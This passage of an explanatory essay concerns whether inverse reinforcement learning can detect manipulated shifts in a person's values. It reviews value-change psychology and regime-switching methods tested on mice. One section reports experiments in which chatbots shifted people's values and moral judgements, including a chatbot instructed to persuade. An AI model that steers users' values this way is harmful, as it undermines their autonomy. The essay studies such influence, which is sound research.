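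Records from before and after someone joins a group are also useful, but only with a comparison group. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* describes a suitable design. People repeatedly divided money between themselves and a stranger. Halfway through, some of them learned how a computer, another person or a group had divided it, while others saw nobody's choices. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices before and after this point, much as an IRL system would, and could use the people who saw nobody's choices to measure how much choices drift anyway. Without such a comparison, a learner would repeat the mistake in the early face studies. If it selected recruits who seemed unusually gentle before joining a unit, many would seem less gentle afterwards even if the unit had no effect on them.

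Watching someone for longer in the same group helps much less. When Asch extended his experiment to 36 misleading rounds, students made errors at about the same rate at the end as near the beginning, and those who had always resisted or nearly always given in changed least.

Some behaviour never occurs when a person is away from the group. A recruit who is cruel to prisoners when he is with his unit has no prisoners at home, so his gentleness there may only reflect a lack of opportunity. People also choose their company. If someone becomes more aggressive after joining a violent gang, the gang may have changed his values, or he may have joined because they were already changing.

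The comparison fails completely for someone who has never lived outside the group. A woman who grew up in a closed religious community may never have met anyone who doesn't share its values. When she prays alone, she may be acting on her own values or on what she has learned others expect, and the learner has never observed her without that influence. It could compare her with people who left the community, but they may have left because they never shared its values.

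## What happens when experimenters set out to change people's values?

In the conformity experiments, researchers mostly had to infer from a rating or a brain scan whether someone's values had changed. Other psychologists ask people directly how important various values are to them, try to change one of those values, and then ask again. In these value-manipulation tasks, the experimenter knows when the influence happened, which value it targeted and, in most designs, what each person said they valued beforehand. Records of ordinary behaviour rarely include this information, so these tasks could be used to test IRL.

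In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (2022), Russo, Danioni and colleagues reviewed 14 articles containing 25 of these experiments. They concluded that experimenters can change how important people say a value is, usually by a small to medium amount, but that it is unclear how often the change lasts.

### Schwartz's ten values

All 25 experiments draw on a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It treats a value as an abstract goal, such as security, that guides a person in many different situations. Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, while values on opposite sides conflict, because acting on one tends to get in the way of the other. Nine of the values fall into four groups:

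| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to you) | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty) | Conservation |
| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security | Openness to change |

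The tenth value, hedonism, lies between stimulation and achievement and belongs partly to both of their groups.

Studies of more than 200 samples from over 70 countries support the circle, according to Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues' *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009). People who rate one value as important tend to rate its neighbours highly too, but not the values opposite it. They can still hold opposing values, and i2Insights' *Understanding values* (2022) explains that they pursue these through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A manager who is ruthless all week and runs a food bank on Saturdays has therefore not necessarily changed values.

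One simple way to connect these values to a reward function is to give each of them a weight:

R(a) = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(a)

Here wᵢ is how important value i is to the person, and sᵢ(a) is how well action a serves that value, which is negative if the action works against it. Suppose working late serves achievement by 1 and benevolence by −1, because it means missing a friend's birthday party. Someone who gives achievement a weight of 2 and benevolence a weight of 1 gets a reward of 1 from working late. If an experimenter moves one unit of weight from achievement to benevolence, the reward falls to −1. If β is 1 and going to the party has a reward of 0, the chance that this person works late falls from 73% to 27%.

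### Accessibility and importance

A value can also influence someone more just because something has reminded them of it. Psychologists call this making the value more *accessible*. Experimenters usually do it by *priming*, which means exposing people to related words or pictures before observing what they do. In one experiment that Russo and colleagues describe, people unscrambled 20 sentences made of words about the environment, which primed universalism.

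Maio and colleagues used similar methods to test whether priming one value also suppresses its opposite. People primed with achievement did better at a puzzle and helped the experimenter less, while people primed with benevolence did worse at the puzzle and helped more. Priming security made people cleaner and less curious, and priming self-direction had the reverse effect. Priming could produce these effects without making anyone care more about achievement or security.

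If kᵢ is how accessible value i is at the moment of choice, the reward that drives the choice becomes Σ kᵢ · wᵢ · sᵢ(a). Choices depend on kᵢ and wᵢ only through their product, so doubling a value's accessibility has the same effect on choices as doubling its importance. But a learner should put a change in accessibility in the choice model, as it would the narrowed attention of someone who has been drinking, and a change in importance in the reward function.

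A questionnaire doesn't easily separate accessibility from importance either. Russo and colleagues point out that someone who rates their values straight after being reminded of one will probably rate that value higher than they otherwise would. An increase measured minutes after a task could therefore be a change in accessibility, in importance or in both. An increase that lasts for weeks is much better evidence that the value became more important.

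### False rankings

Maio and colleagues also tried to change importance itself. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values, four from each of four groups. Most of the students then saw a made-up ranking, presented as the average of other Cardiff students' rankings, with the four values from one group at the top. They compared it with their own ranking, read an explanation of what people with those priorities care about, and wrote their own explanation of why their fellow students might have chosen them. A control group did a memory exercise instead. Finally, everyone ranked 16 new values, four from each group.

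The table shows how many places each group of values rose or fell on average.

| Group at the top of the false ranking | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
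| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

Some values in a ranking have to fall when others rise, but almost all of the fall was in the opposite group rather than spread over all three of the other groups. The students did not copy this pattern from the false ranking, which put the opposite values at about the same level as the unrelated ones. They couldn't have copied individual positions either, because the second list contained different values.

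The students may still have been complying. A student who has just read that her peers admire loyalty and helpfulness can guess that they would also admire honesty and forgiveness. Only nine students said they suspected an attempt to change their values, and the analysis excludes them, but someone can want to fit in without suspecting anything. The researchers measured the change only once, immediately after the task, and did not observe any behaviour in this experiment.

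### A lesson in kindness

*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) measured behaviour and tested for effects after a delay. Its 30-minute exercise aims to make benevolence more important to participants. According to Russo and colleagues, participants read about scientific evidence that helping others is beneficial and about how many people do it. They then ticked off common kind acts on a checklist, wrote about a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. A control group did similar exercises about whether personality can change.

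Across three experiments with 142 students, the exercise raised the importance students gave to benevolence by 0.53 standard deviations at first and by 0.43 after four weeks. It also raised their willingness to volunteer by 0.64 standard deviations. These effect sizes come from the review, which agrees with Arieli and colleagues on the results but gets some details of the experiments wrong. It places the first experiment in Israel, but Arieli and colleagues report that it was in the United States. It also attributes the four-week result to an "Experiment 4", but they report only three experiments, the last of which had the four-week delay.

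The two effect sizes for values, however, seem to describe how much the treated students changed, without subtracting any change in the control group. The review gives the tests' statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of that size, as 69% and 73%. We would expect those figures from comparing 18 and 29 people before and after the exercise.

The volunteering result makes it less likely that the questionnaire answers reflected only accessibility or politeness, but someone who has just written an argument for kindness may also agree to help to seem consistent. The four-week result is harder to explain this way and is probably the best evidence in the review that a short exercise can change what people value, at least according to their own reports.

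### Arguments, pictures and reminders of death

Some experimenters try to change values with arguments. Many values are what psychologists call *truisms*, beliefs so widely shared that people have never needed to defend them. Someone who has always taken equality for granted may have little to say when it is attacked. Blankenship and colleagues, whose work Russo and colleagues review, found that students who read a message against equality became less favourable towards it and less confident in their view. Bernard, Maio and Olson asked students to think through arguments about equality before they read an attack on it. These students then considered equality more important than a control group did, by 0.57 standard deviations. The effect had the same direction whether they argued for equality or against it, which suggests that practice in thinking about a value can protect it.

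Other experiments rely on cues. Ye and Ng showed 179 students ten pictures of either Western or Chinese culture. The Western pictures raised the importance of the personally focused values, self-enhancement and openness to change, by 0.40 standard deviations. The Chinese pictures raised the importance of the socially focused values, self-transcendence and conservation, by 0.43. No group saw neutral pictures.

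Reminders of death can have opposite effects on people's concern for others, depending on what comes before them. Joireman and Duell had students think about either their own death or a toothache. Among students who were initially interested mainly in their own success, thinking about death increased their concern for others. But when such students had first read a story about an admired, self-interested student, thinking about death reduced that concern. To correct a record for this influence, someone would need to know about both the story and the reminder.

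The largest effects in the review come from its smallest experiment, in which four people lived for 180 days in a sealed habitat that simulated a space mission. They filled in the same questionnaire before, during and after their stay. Benevolence rose by about two standard deviations and universalism fell by nearly as much. Russo and colleagues infer that adapting to a new situation is the most effective way to change values. Four volunteers without a control group are very weak evidence for this, though it is plausible because people in a small crew depend on each other.

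### The automatic and reflective routes

Many of these tasks fit Bardi and Goodwin's theory, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, that values can change in two ways. On the automatic route, something in a person's surroundings activates a value without the person noticing. Bardi and Goodwin imagine a newcomer from a collectivist country whose flatmate invites her, in the local language, to a spa. The language activates values such as hedonism, so she thinks about the pleasure of the trip, whereas at home she might have thought about the cost. The cultural pictures work in a similar way. On the effortful route, something makes the person reconsider how important a value is, as in the equality experiments. Arieli's exercise uses both routes.

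A change by the automatic route tends to fade because people's established values are connected to much more of what they know and do. The newcomer's usual concern for security comes to mind whenever she pays rent or calls her parents, while she receives the spa invitation only once. If she hears the language every day for years, the new values gradually form their own connections and can become dominant.

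Reflection doesn't guarantee a lasting change either. Bardi and Goodwin expect the effect of a single challenge to fade by either route, because people soon stop thinking about their values and go back to acting on the old ones. They expect it to last only if someone thinks hard enough to connect the new view to many parts of their life, for example in a long discussion, so that later reminders bring back the arguments as well. People can also notice a deliberate challenge and resist it, which they can't do with an influence they are unaware of.

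The theory also predicts that the strongest real-world influences should be those that repeat the same cues and challenges daily, such as moving abroad, having a child or starting a new job. In one long-running study that Bardi and Goodwin cite, employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed ten years later. Short laboratory tasks may therefore produce much less change in people's values than these influences can.

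Bardi and Goodwin suggest thinking of the values of someone who responds strongly to cues as varying around a personal average. The values of a person who speaks one language at work and another at home might move back and forth several times a day. A learner that treated every movement as a value shift would divide this person's record into hundreds of short periods, each with its own values, when a single set of values that become more or less accessible might explain the whole record.

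### Weaknesses in the evidence

Most participants in the 25 experiments were undergraduates, and most were women. Sample sizes ranged from 4 to 276. Seven experiments did not measure values before the task, and only two, Arieli's and Hirose's, followed people up for long enough to show whether the change lasted. In Hirose's experiment, students imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. This raised the importance of their values at first, but after three months the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that Japanese politics at the time may have reinforced the last two.

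Nearly all the evidence about importance is self-reported, often minutes after a task with a fairly obvious moral. Students who have spent half an hour writing about kindness can guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Adding a control group that spends as long on an unrelated task doesn't solve this, because the control students have no similar reason to report more kindness.

The results are also suspiciously consistent. Russo and colleagues state that every task had a significant effect. If each experiment had about a 70% chance of detecting a real effect, as their figures imply for Arieli's, we would expect only 17 or 18 of the 25 to detect one. They acknowledge that journals often don't publish unsuccessful experiments, and their search excluded unpublished work, so the true effects are probably smaller than the published ones.

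Priming has a particularly bad reputation, because other laboratories failed to reproduce some of its best-known effects on behaviour. In response, *Understanding Prime-to-Behavior Effects* (Wheeler, DeMarree and Petty, 2014) sets out conditions that affect whether such effects occur and whether an experiment is likely to detect them. In the RSA's *In search of a prime example* (2013), Greg Maio and Tim Kasser object that it makes little sense to question priming in general. A later meta-analysis of 351 studies, *Priming Behavior* (2023), supports them to some extent, with an average effect on behaviour of 0.37 standard deviations. But an average of published studies is subject to their publication bias, and it can't show that any particular prime works. A learner should not assume that a word or picture in someone's surroundings changed their behaviour just because one experiment found such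 an effect.

### Conversations with an AI

Recent experiments have tested whether talking to a chatbot can change people's values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) avoids several weaknesses of earlier studies. The researchers preregistered their experiment, publishing their plan in advance, and recruited 200 American adults instead of students. They told participants that the study was about giving advice and revealed only at the end that they were studying values.

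Each participant read three real dilemmas. In one, someone has to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. After each dilemma, the participant wrote advice and answered 19 questions about their own values. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed text that AI models had written. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any value.

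The conversations shifted people towards self-enhancement and openness to change and away from the social values, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) compared with the fixed text. These effects are about as large as those of tasks designed to change values. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference was close to zero. Because the change disappeared within one short session, it looks much more like a change in how easily the values came to mind than in how important they were to people.

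Chatbots that try to persuade may have longer-lasting effects. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts did not change significantly. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

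Like the early face experiments, this design is vulnerable to regression to the mean, because the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. The acts in the control condition started near the middle, at about 5.4, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

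The result is also weak evidence of a change in values. Participants rated the same acts again after hearing arguments about them, and may have changed their beliefs about how much harm nepotism does. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders did not change consistently. A person can judge one manager more kindly without caring less about fairness. Other experiments measure something even narrower. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people stated their preferred level of defence spending before and after talking to a chatbot that framed the issue in terms of values.

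### A test for IRL

These experiments suggest a way to test whether an IRL system can detect a value shift and recover the earlier values. The researchers would know when the influence took place, while the system would be given only the behaviour.

For example, 200 adults could each make 250 choices over several days between keeping money and giving it away. The researchers would carry out some of the choices, picked at random, as Crockett and colleagues did with choices about shocks. Half of the adults would then do Arieli's benevolence exercise and the other half the exercise about personality. Everyone would make another 250 choices over the following days. The IRL system would receive each person's choices in order, but no information about the exercises. It would have to report whether the person's values had shifted and, if so, at which choice and what the person valued before.

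The researchers could score three things:

- how often the system reports a shift in people who did the benevolence exercise, compared with people who didn't
- how many choices separate the reported shift from the real one
- how well the earlier reward function predicts 50 choices from before the exercise that the researchers kept back

The third score is the most important, and it should be compared with the scores of two other systems. An ordinary IRL system, which fits one reward function to the whole record, shows whether looking for a shift helps at all. A system that is given the date of the exercise shows how much worse the tested system does because it has to find the date itself.

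Questionnaires would be useful as a secondary check. Their scores don't convert into units of reward, so the researchers could only check whether the people the system scores as most benevolent also give benevolence the highest ratings. Rahman and colleagues note that asking people about their values can change those values, so half of the participants should skip the questionnaires.

The choices should involve more than one kind of value. According to the circle, someone who comes to value benevolence more will also care less about status and success, while their taste for novelty or tradition will stay about the same. A new belief about one charity, such as the new employee's belief about the donkey sanctuary, should affect only donations to that charity. The pattern across different choices could therefore help the system distinguish a change in values from a new belief.

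The main difficulty is that the shifts are small. Suppose the exercise raises someone's preference for giving from 0 to 0.5 units. With β at 1, they give 62% of the time instead of 50%. Even a system that knew the date of the exercise would need about 250 choices before it and 250 after to have an 80% chance of detecting this change in one person. About ten choices before and ten after would usually be enough to detect the effect of the drug that reverses a preference of 2 units. The ordinary IRL system would also do little harm, since it would infer a preference of about 0.25 from the whole record, compared with 0 before the exercise.

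Pooling people's choices makes a shift in values easier to detect. Ten choices before and ten after from each of 50 people would probably reveal the average shift, but not whose values had changed. Stronger or repeated influence would make the test more informative. *Altruism in governance*, by Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, describes a suitable format. Junior ministers in Pakistan received empathy training in stages over several weeks, while a comparison group studied macroeconomics.

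Rahman's experiment could provide an easier first attempt, because every participant wrote advice before, just after and some time after the influence. The researchers did not score which side of the dilemma the advice favoured, so someone would have to score it first. If the advice moved towards personal ambition in the second dilemma and back in the third, a system that pooled the participants should find a brief departure from otherwise stable values. If the advice didn't move, the questionnaire recorded a change that had no visible effect on what people recommended, and an IRL system could not detect that change from the advice.

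## Can a long record of behaviour reveal that a manipulation took place?

A learner that observes ordinary life doesn't know whether or when anyone influenced the person. One proposal is to give it a longer record. If someone takes a drug on one day in a hundred, a ten-day record has about a 10% chance of including a dose and a 300-day record about a 95% chance. The learner could then treat behaviour in the hours after each dose as reflecting other values, and infer the person's sober values from the rest.

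A long record of behaviour could reveal a manipulation in two ways. It might include the cause, such as the person swallowing a pill, or it might show only that the person starts to behave differently.

### Seeing the cause

A learner that sees a person take a drug and knows what the drug does needs to observe hardly any behaviour to suspect a value shift. If it knows that the drug reverses the values of half the people who take it, it can assign a 50% chance to a shift as soon as the person swallows the pill.

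But many records leave out the cause. A spiked drink looks the same on camera as an ordinary one, and when a recruit slowly comes to admire his unit's brutality, no single event marks the change. Even when the cause is on record, the learner may not be able to pick it out from everything else recorded, such as breakfast, phone calls and the weather. It could compare how people behave after each kind of event with how they behave at other times, but if people drink when they are already angry, drinking will seem to make them angry. The researchers in the drug experiments avoided this problem by choosing at random who got the drug, which doesn't happen in ordinary life.

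### Seeing only the change

A *regime* is a stretch of a trajectory during which one reward function governs the person's behaviour. Suppose the drug reverses a preference of 2 units for refraining from harm, so that the person refrains 88% of the time in the sober regime and 12% in the drugged one. Suppose also that the learner knows both regimes and assigns odds of 1 to 1,000 that a shift happened at a given moment.

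A harmful act is 7.4 times as likely in the drugged regime as in the sober one, so by Bayes' rule each harmful act after that moment multiplies the odds of a shift by 7.4. Each time the person refrains, the odds fall by the same factor. The logarithm of 7.4 is 2, and a drugged person harms 88% of the time, so the logarithm of the odds rises on average by:

(0.88 − 0.12) × 2 ≈ 1.52 per act

The log odds have to rise by ln(1,000), or 6.9, to get from 1 in 1,000 to even odds. At 1.52 per act, this takes about 5 acts. A reversal of weaker preferences takes many more acts to detect.

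| Refrains when sober | Refrains when drugged | Effect of one harmful act on the odds | Acts needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | × 55 | 2 |
| 88% | 12% | × 7.4 | 5 |
| 73% | 27% | × 2.7 | 15 |
| 60% | 40% | × 1.5 | 85 |

An act here means an occasion on which the person could have harmed someone. To reach the 85 acts in the last row before a six-hour drug wore off, the person would need such an occasion every four minutes. A learner that sees the doses has a big advantage because it can combine evidence from many of them, so five choices after each of 17 doses would also be enough.

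The calculation assumes the learner already knows both regimes. If it knows only the sober one, and considers every possible rate of harm after the shift equally likely, the shift is not much harder to detect. Six acts, five of them harmful, would still bring the odds to about even in the 88% case, and the 60% case would take a little over 100 acts instead of 85. If the learner knows neither regime, detection is much harder, because the learner has to estimate both from the same record it is searching for a shift.

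Longer records also produce more false alarms. Four harmful acts in a row raise the odds of a shift to about 3 to 1. Over 10,000 choices, a person in the 88% case who never takes the drug will produce about two such runs by chance. The learner can require stronger evidence before it reports a shift, but then it will miss some short shifts.

### Could one set of values explain the whole record?

Economists have a test, originally for shoppers, that doesn't require knowing any regimes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses it to work out whether an enemy's radar is pursuing a goal.

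Suppose a woman spends £10 a week on drinks for herself and meals for a homeless shelter. In the first week a meal costs £2 and a drink £1, and she buys four meals and two drinks. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys two meals and four drinks. The second basket would have cost only £8 in the first week, so her first choice implies that she preferred the first basket. The first basket would also have cost only £8 in the second week, so her second choice implies that she preferred the second basket. No fixed utility function that increases with both meals and drinks can explain both choices.

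The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer ones that span several weeks. Afriat's theorem states that a single unchanging utility function can explain a set of purchases if and only if they satisfy the axiom.

The basic test allows no mistakes, so one careless purchase can look like a change in values. Krishnamurthy also covers a statistical version for noisy data. The test can also miss a complete reversal, which is a more serious problem for detecting manipulation. If prices had stayed the same and the woman had gone from buying only meals to buying only drinks, she would have passed, because someone who is indifferent between the two baskets could buy either. The test works only when circumstances change in a way that exposes the contradiction.

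### Finding regimes without labels

Animals often change goals, so neuroscientists have developed methods that look for regimes directly. Several research groups have tried these methods on the same recordings of mice exploring a maze with 127 junctions in the dark for seven hours. At each junction, a mouse could go left, go right, turn back or stay. Ten mice had restricted access to water outside the maze, and could drink from a port at the end of a passage in the maze. Another ten had as much water as they wanted and no port in the maze.

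The methods differ mainly in how they assume goals change. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that goals change gradually. Their method, DIRL, represents the reward as a mixture of a few "goal maps", which assign a value to every place in the maze:

r(s, t) = Σ αₖ(t) · uₖ(s)

Here uₖ(s) is the value of place s on map k, and αₖ(t) is the weight of that map at time t. Each weight changes by a small random step at every moment, so it can drift but is unlikely to jump. DIRL alternates between improving the maps and the weights until neither changes much. For the thirsty mice, it found one map with a high value at the water port and another with a high value at the entrance, where the mice lived. The water map had more weight at the start of a trip, and after about six seconds the entrance became the more rewarding place.

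*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes that goals change abruptly. In its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), an animal has a small number of complete reward functions and follows one at a time. It switches between them according to a *hidden Markov chain*. "Hidden" means that nobody observes which reward function is active, and "Markov" means that the chance of switching depends only on the current one. A thirsty mouse might have a 5% chance of becoming tired at each step, however long it has been thirsty.

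HIQL predicted the mice's choices better than DIRL, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that goals probably change in steps. But the comparison is somewhat biased against gradual change, because part of HIQL's advantage comes from doing ordinary IRL better. In a simulated grid world, HIQL beat DIRL even when both used only one reward function and nothing could switch.

In HIQL, the chance of a switch can't depend on what has just happened to the animal. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) fix this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. Their method, SWIRL, lets the chance of switching also depend on where the animal is. A mouse at the water port has probably just drunk, so it is likely to start looking for something else. SWIRL also lets the reward depend on the last few places the animal visited.

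This feature would help detect manipulation. If the description of a person's situation included having just taken a drug, a method like SWIRL could learn that switches tend to follow doses. It could then use the dose and the change in behaviour together, without anyone specifying in advance which events matter.

### How PRISM works

SWIRL has a short memory because each extra place it remembers in the maze multiplies the number of possible situations by 127. Remembering two places instead of one raises the number from 127 to 16,129. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the list of recent places with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything so far. PRISM could therefore represent influences that build up over time, such as fatigue or, in a person, weeks of social pressure.

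The researchers choose the number of regimes. PRISM begins with a guess at the reward function for each regime and then repeats three steps:

1. For every choice in the record, it estimates the probability that each regime produced that choice. It multiplies the network's current probability for the regime by the probability of the choice in that regime, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
2. It trains the network to predict these probabilities from the history. In the maze experiments, it also penalised the network for changing its mind too often.
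3. It runs IRL once for each regime, on the whole record, giving each choice a weight equal to the probability from step 1.

Suppose that PRISM is analysing the 88% case and the network gives the drugged regime a probability of 5%. The person then harms someone. Step 1 gives:

(0.05 × 0.88) / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12) ≈ 28%

28% of this act counts towards the drugged reward function and 72% towards the sober one. If the network had learned that people often become violent after a certain pill, and the person had just taken one, it might have started with a 50% probability that the person was drugged, and 88% of the act would then count towards the drugged reward function. With each round, the regimes should become more distinct, making choices easier to assign to them.

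Sheng and colleagues tested whether PRISM could track an agent's growing frustration in a simulated world where each barrier the agent meets makes it more frustrated and more likely to give up. PRISM's estimate of whether the agent had given up rose with the hidden frustration and changed sharply after several barriers.

They then divided the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. When PRISM was fitted with three regimes, the mice headed for the water in one, headed home in another and wandered in the third. On trajectories not used in training, PRISM's average log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual choice a probability of 52% and SWIRL gave it 48%. Guessing at random among the four actions would give 25%.

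This difference may overstate PRISM's advantage. In the maze experiments, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took at that step. If the score uses the network's output for the same step, its input already contains the choice it is supposed to help predict.

The scores also can't settle how many regimes there are, because they keep rising as the researchers add more.

| Number of regimes | Log-likelihood on unseen trajectories | Typical probability of the actual choice |
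|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

Sheng and colleagues chose three regimes because adding more brought smaller gains, and because the mice had two obvious goals, water and home, and exploration made a third. Nobody has a similar list of goals for a human life. A learner that kept adding regimes as long as its predictions improved could divide a stable person into six regimes. Zhu and colleagues used a score that penalises extra regimes, and the best-scoring model for the same mice had two.

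PRISM also needs the complete record before it starts, so it could help a learner clean up old demonstrations but couldn't warn anyone while a person is being manipulated.

### Mice with a known reason to change

The maze experiment partly tests whether these methods find real influences, because the researchers knew which mice were short of water. Zhu and colleagues ran HIQL separately on the two groups, without including the water restriction in its input. For the water-restricted mice, it found one regime in which they took the shortest route to the water port, which the researchers labelled "thirsty", and another in which they went back to the entrance and stayed there, labelled "tired". For the other mice, it found regimes labelled "exploring" and "tired", but no water-seeking regime.

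The groups differed in more than thirst, however. The second group had no water port, so those mice could not have learned to visit one even if they had been thirsty. A better test would put the same mice in the same maze on thirsty and non-thirsty days. Ke and colleagues mention earlier work that comes closer to this, in which researchers used IRL to find different strategies in worms that had recently eaten and worms that had not. But those researchers already knew which worms had eaten, so they didn't have to discover the two conditions from behaviour.

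The mouse experiment also shows a limit of the long-record proposal. The mice were already thirsty when they entered the maze, so HIQL detected the change within each trip, when a thirsty mouse drank and went home, but not the researchers' earlier restriction of the mice's water. Someone who had only the first group's recordings would reasonably conclude that mice like that corner of the maze at first and then get bored of it. The unusual cause of the first group's behaviour became apparent only by comparison with a second group.

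### Infinitely many histories fit the same behaviour

All of these methods have to make assumptions about how values change, because if values may change at any time, infinitely many reward histories fit any behaviour perfectly (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*). This is true even if the learner knows exactly how likely the person is to take each action at every moment, and knows that the person plans ahead in the standard noisy way.

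The formula for these histories, which comes from earlier work, is:

r(s, a, t) = ln π(a | s, t) + ν(s, t) − γ · E[ν(s′, t+1)]

Here π(a | s, t) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s at time t. The function ν describes how good the person's prospects are in each state at each time, and E averages these prospects over the states that could come next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the person values the next moment relative to the present one. For any ν the learner chooses, the formula returns a reward history that produces exactly the observed behaviour.

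Suppose a woman saves £200 a month for two years and then spends it all on a boat. Perhaps she wanted a boat all along, or perhaps she loved saving for its own sake until something changed her values and made her love spending. These histories differ in how good it was for her to have money in the bank during those two years. ν describes how good it was, but her behaviour doesn't reveal it.

The ambiguity arises because her choices affect what she can do later. If an action has no later consequences, ν adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't change the preference between them. In the example of the person who harms or refrains, each choice therefore reveals the preference at that moment, provided the choice model is right. Most important decisions in life do affect later options, as saving for a boat does.

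Shehab and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by assuming that values change rarely. They look for the history with the fewest switches, using a search that starts at the end of the record:

1. Find the longest final stretch of behaviour that a single reward function can explain.
2. Mark a switch at the start of that stretch.
3. Repeat the search on everything before the switch, until it reaches the beginning.

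The search runs backwards because a person who plans ahead acts partly on what they expect later, so the learner has to work out the later rewards first. To check whether one reward function can explain a stretch, the learner solves a set of linear equations. Shehab and colleagues prove that no history has fewer switches than the one this search finds. This is because a reward function that explains a stretch also explains any part of it, so making each stretch as long as possible never creates an extra switch earlier on.

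The proof assumes that the learner has the exact probability of every action at every moment, but with real data it must estimate these probabilities. Shehab and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid of 25 squares whose rewards changed five times in 50 steps, and counted how many changes the search found.

| Simulated trajectories | Average number of switches found, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
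| 400,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With 200,000 trajectories, which give an average of 8,000 visits to each square at each step, the search still missed about four of the five switches. It allows for errors in the estimated probabilities and picks the simplest history within that margin, so it finds fewer switches when it has less data. It never found more switches than there were. A learner that used this rule would be much more likely to miss a manipulation than to report one that didn't happen.

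More importantly, every simulated trajectory had its five changes at the same five steps, but a person lives through each day only once, so no recording could show what they would do on the same day a million times over. HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM need far less data because they assume that the same few regimes keep coming back, which lets them combine choices from different times. That assumption is sensible for someone who gets drunk every Friday, but not for someone who joins a cult once.

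Choosing the explanation with the fewest switches can also miss a real value shift. Suppose the woman saves for two years to visit her sister, then meets a religious group that pressures her into giving it all her savings. The whole record fits a single reward function under which she always wanted to give her savings to such a group, so the rule detects no switch.

The learner can also miss a shift when the record includes its cause. A compound preference like the one in Armstrong's heroin model, with one part for when the person is sober and another for when they are drugged, can explain the behaviour without any switch in the reward function. A designer who wants the learner to find a shift therefore has to let the drug affect when the reward function switches, but exclude it from the reward function itself. This is another assumption that can't be learned from the data.

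### Slow, early and permanent changes

The figures of five and 85 acts assume a sudden shift. Suppose instead that someone's preference for refraining from harm falls steadily from 2 units to −2 over 1,000 choices. They refrain about 86% of the time in the first hundred choices and 14% in the last hundred, so the learner can infer with certainty that something changed, but not when. Between two neighbouring sets of a hundred choices in the middle, the rate falls from about 55% to 45%, and two samples from a person who hadn't changed would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

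HIQL would probably represent this gradual change as one or two sudden changes at arbitrary dates. DIRL can represent gradual change, but Ashwood and colleagues report that it needs over a hundred trajectories, and they used a clustering algorithm to select ones that followed a similar course. A person who becomes radicalised over five years provides only one trajectory. DIRL also assumes that values drift all the time, so drift alone would not indicate that anything unusual had happened.

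If the manipulation happened before the record begins, the learner has no sober behaviour to compare with, as with the thirsty mice. If the effect then wears off, the record contains a change, but the learner may interpret it backwards. A person who is drugged for the first month and sober for the second appears to have stable, violent values until something disrupts them. A learner that assumes the earliest behaviour reflects the person's own values would label their recovery as the manipulation.

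A learner can detect a change in behaviour more easily when the manipulation is permanent than when a drug wears off, because it can observe as many acts as it needs, but it is harder to recognise the change as manipulation. With a drug taken repeatedly, the same altered behaviour appears after each dose and the same sober behaviour returns afterwards. A permanent manipulation changes behaviour once and the earlier behaviour does not return, which is also what happens when a person changes their mind.

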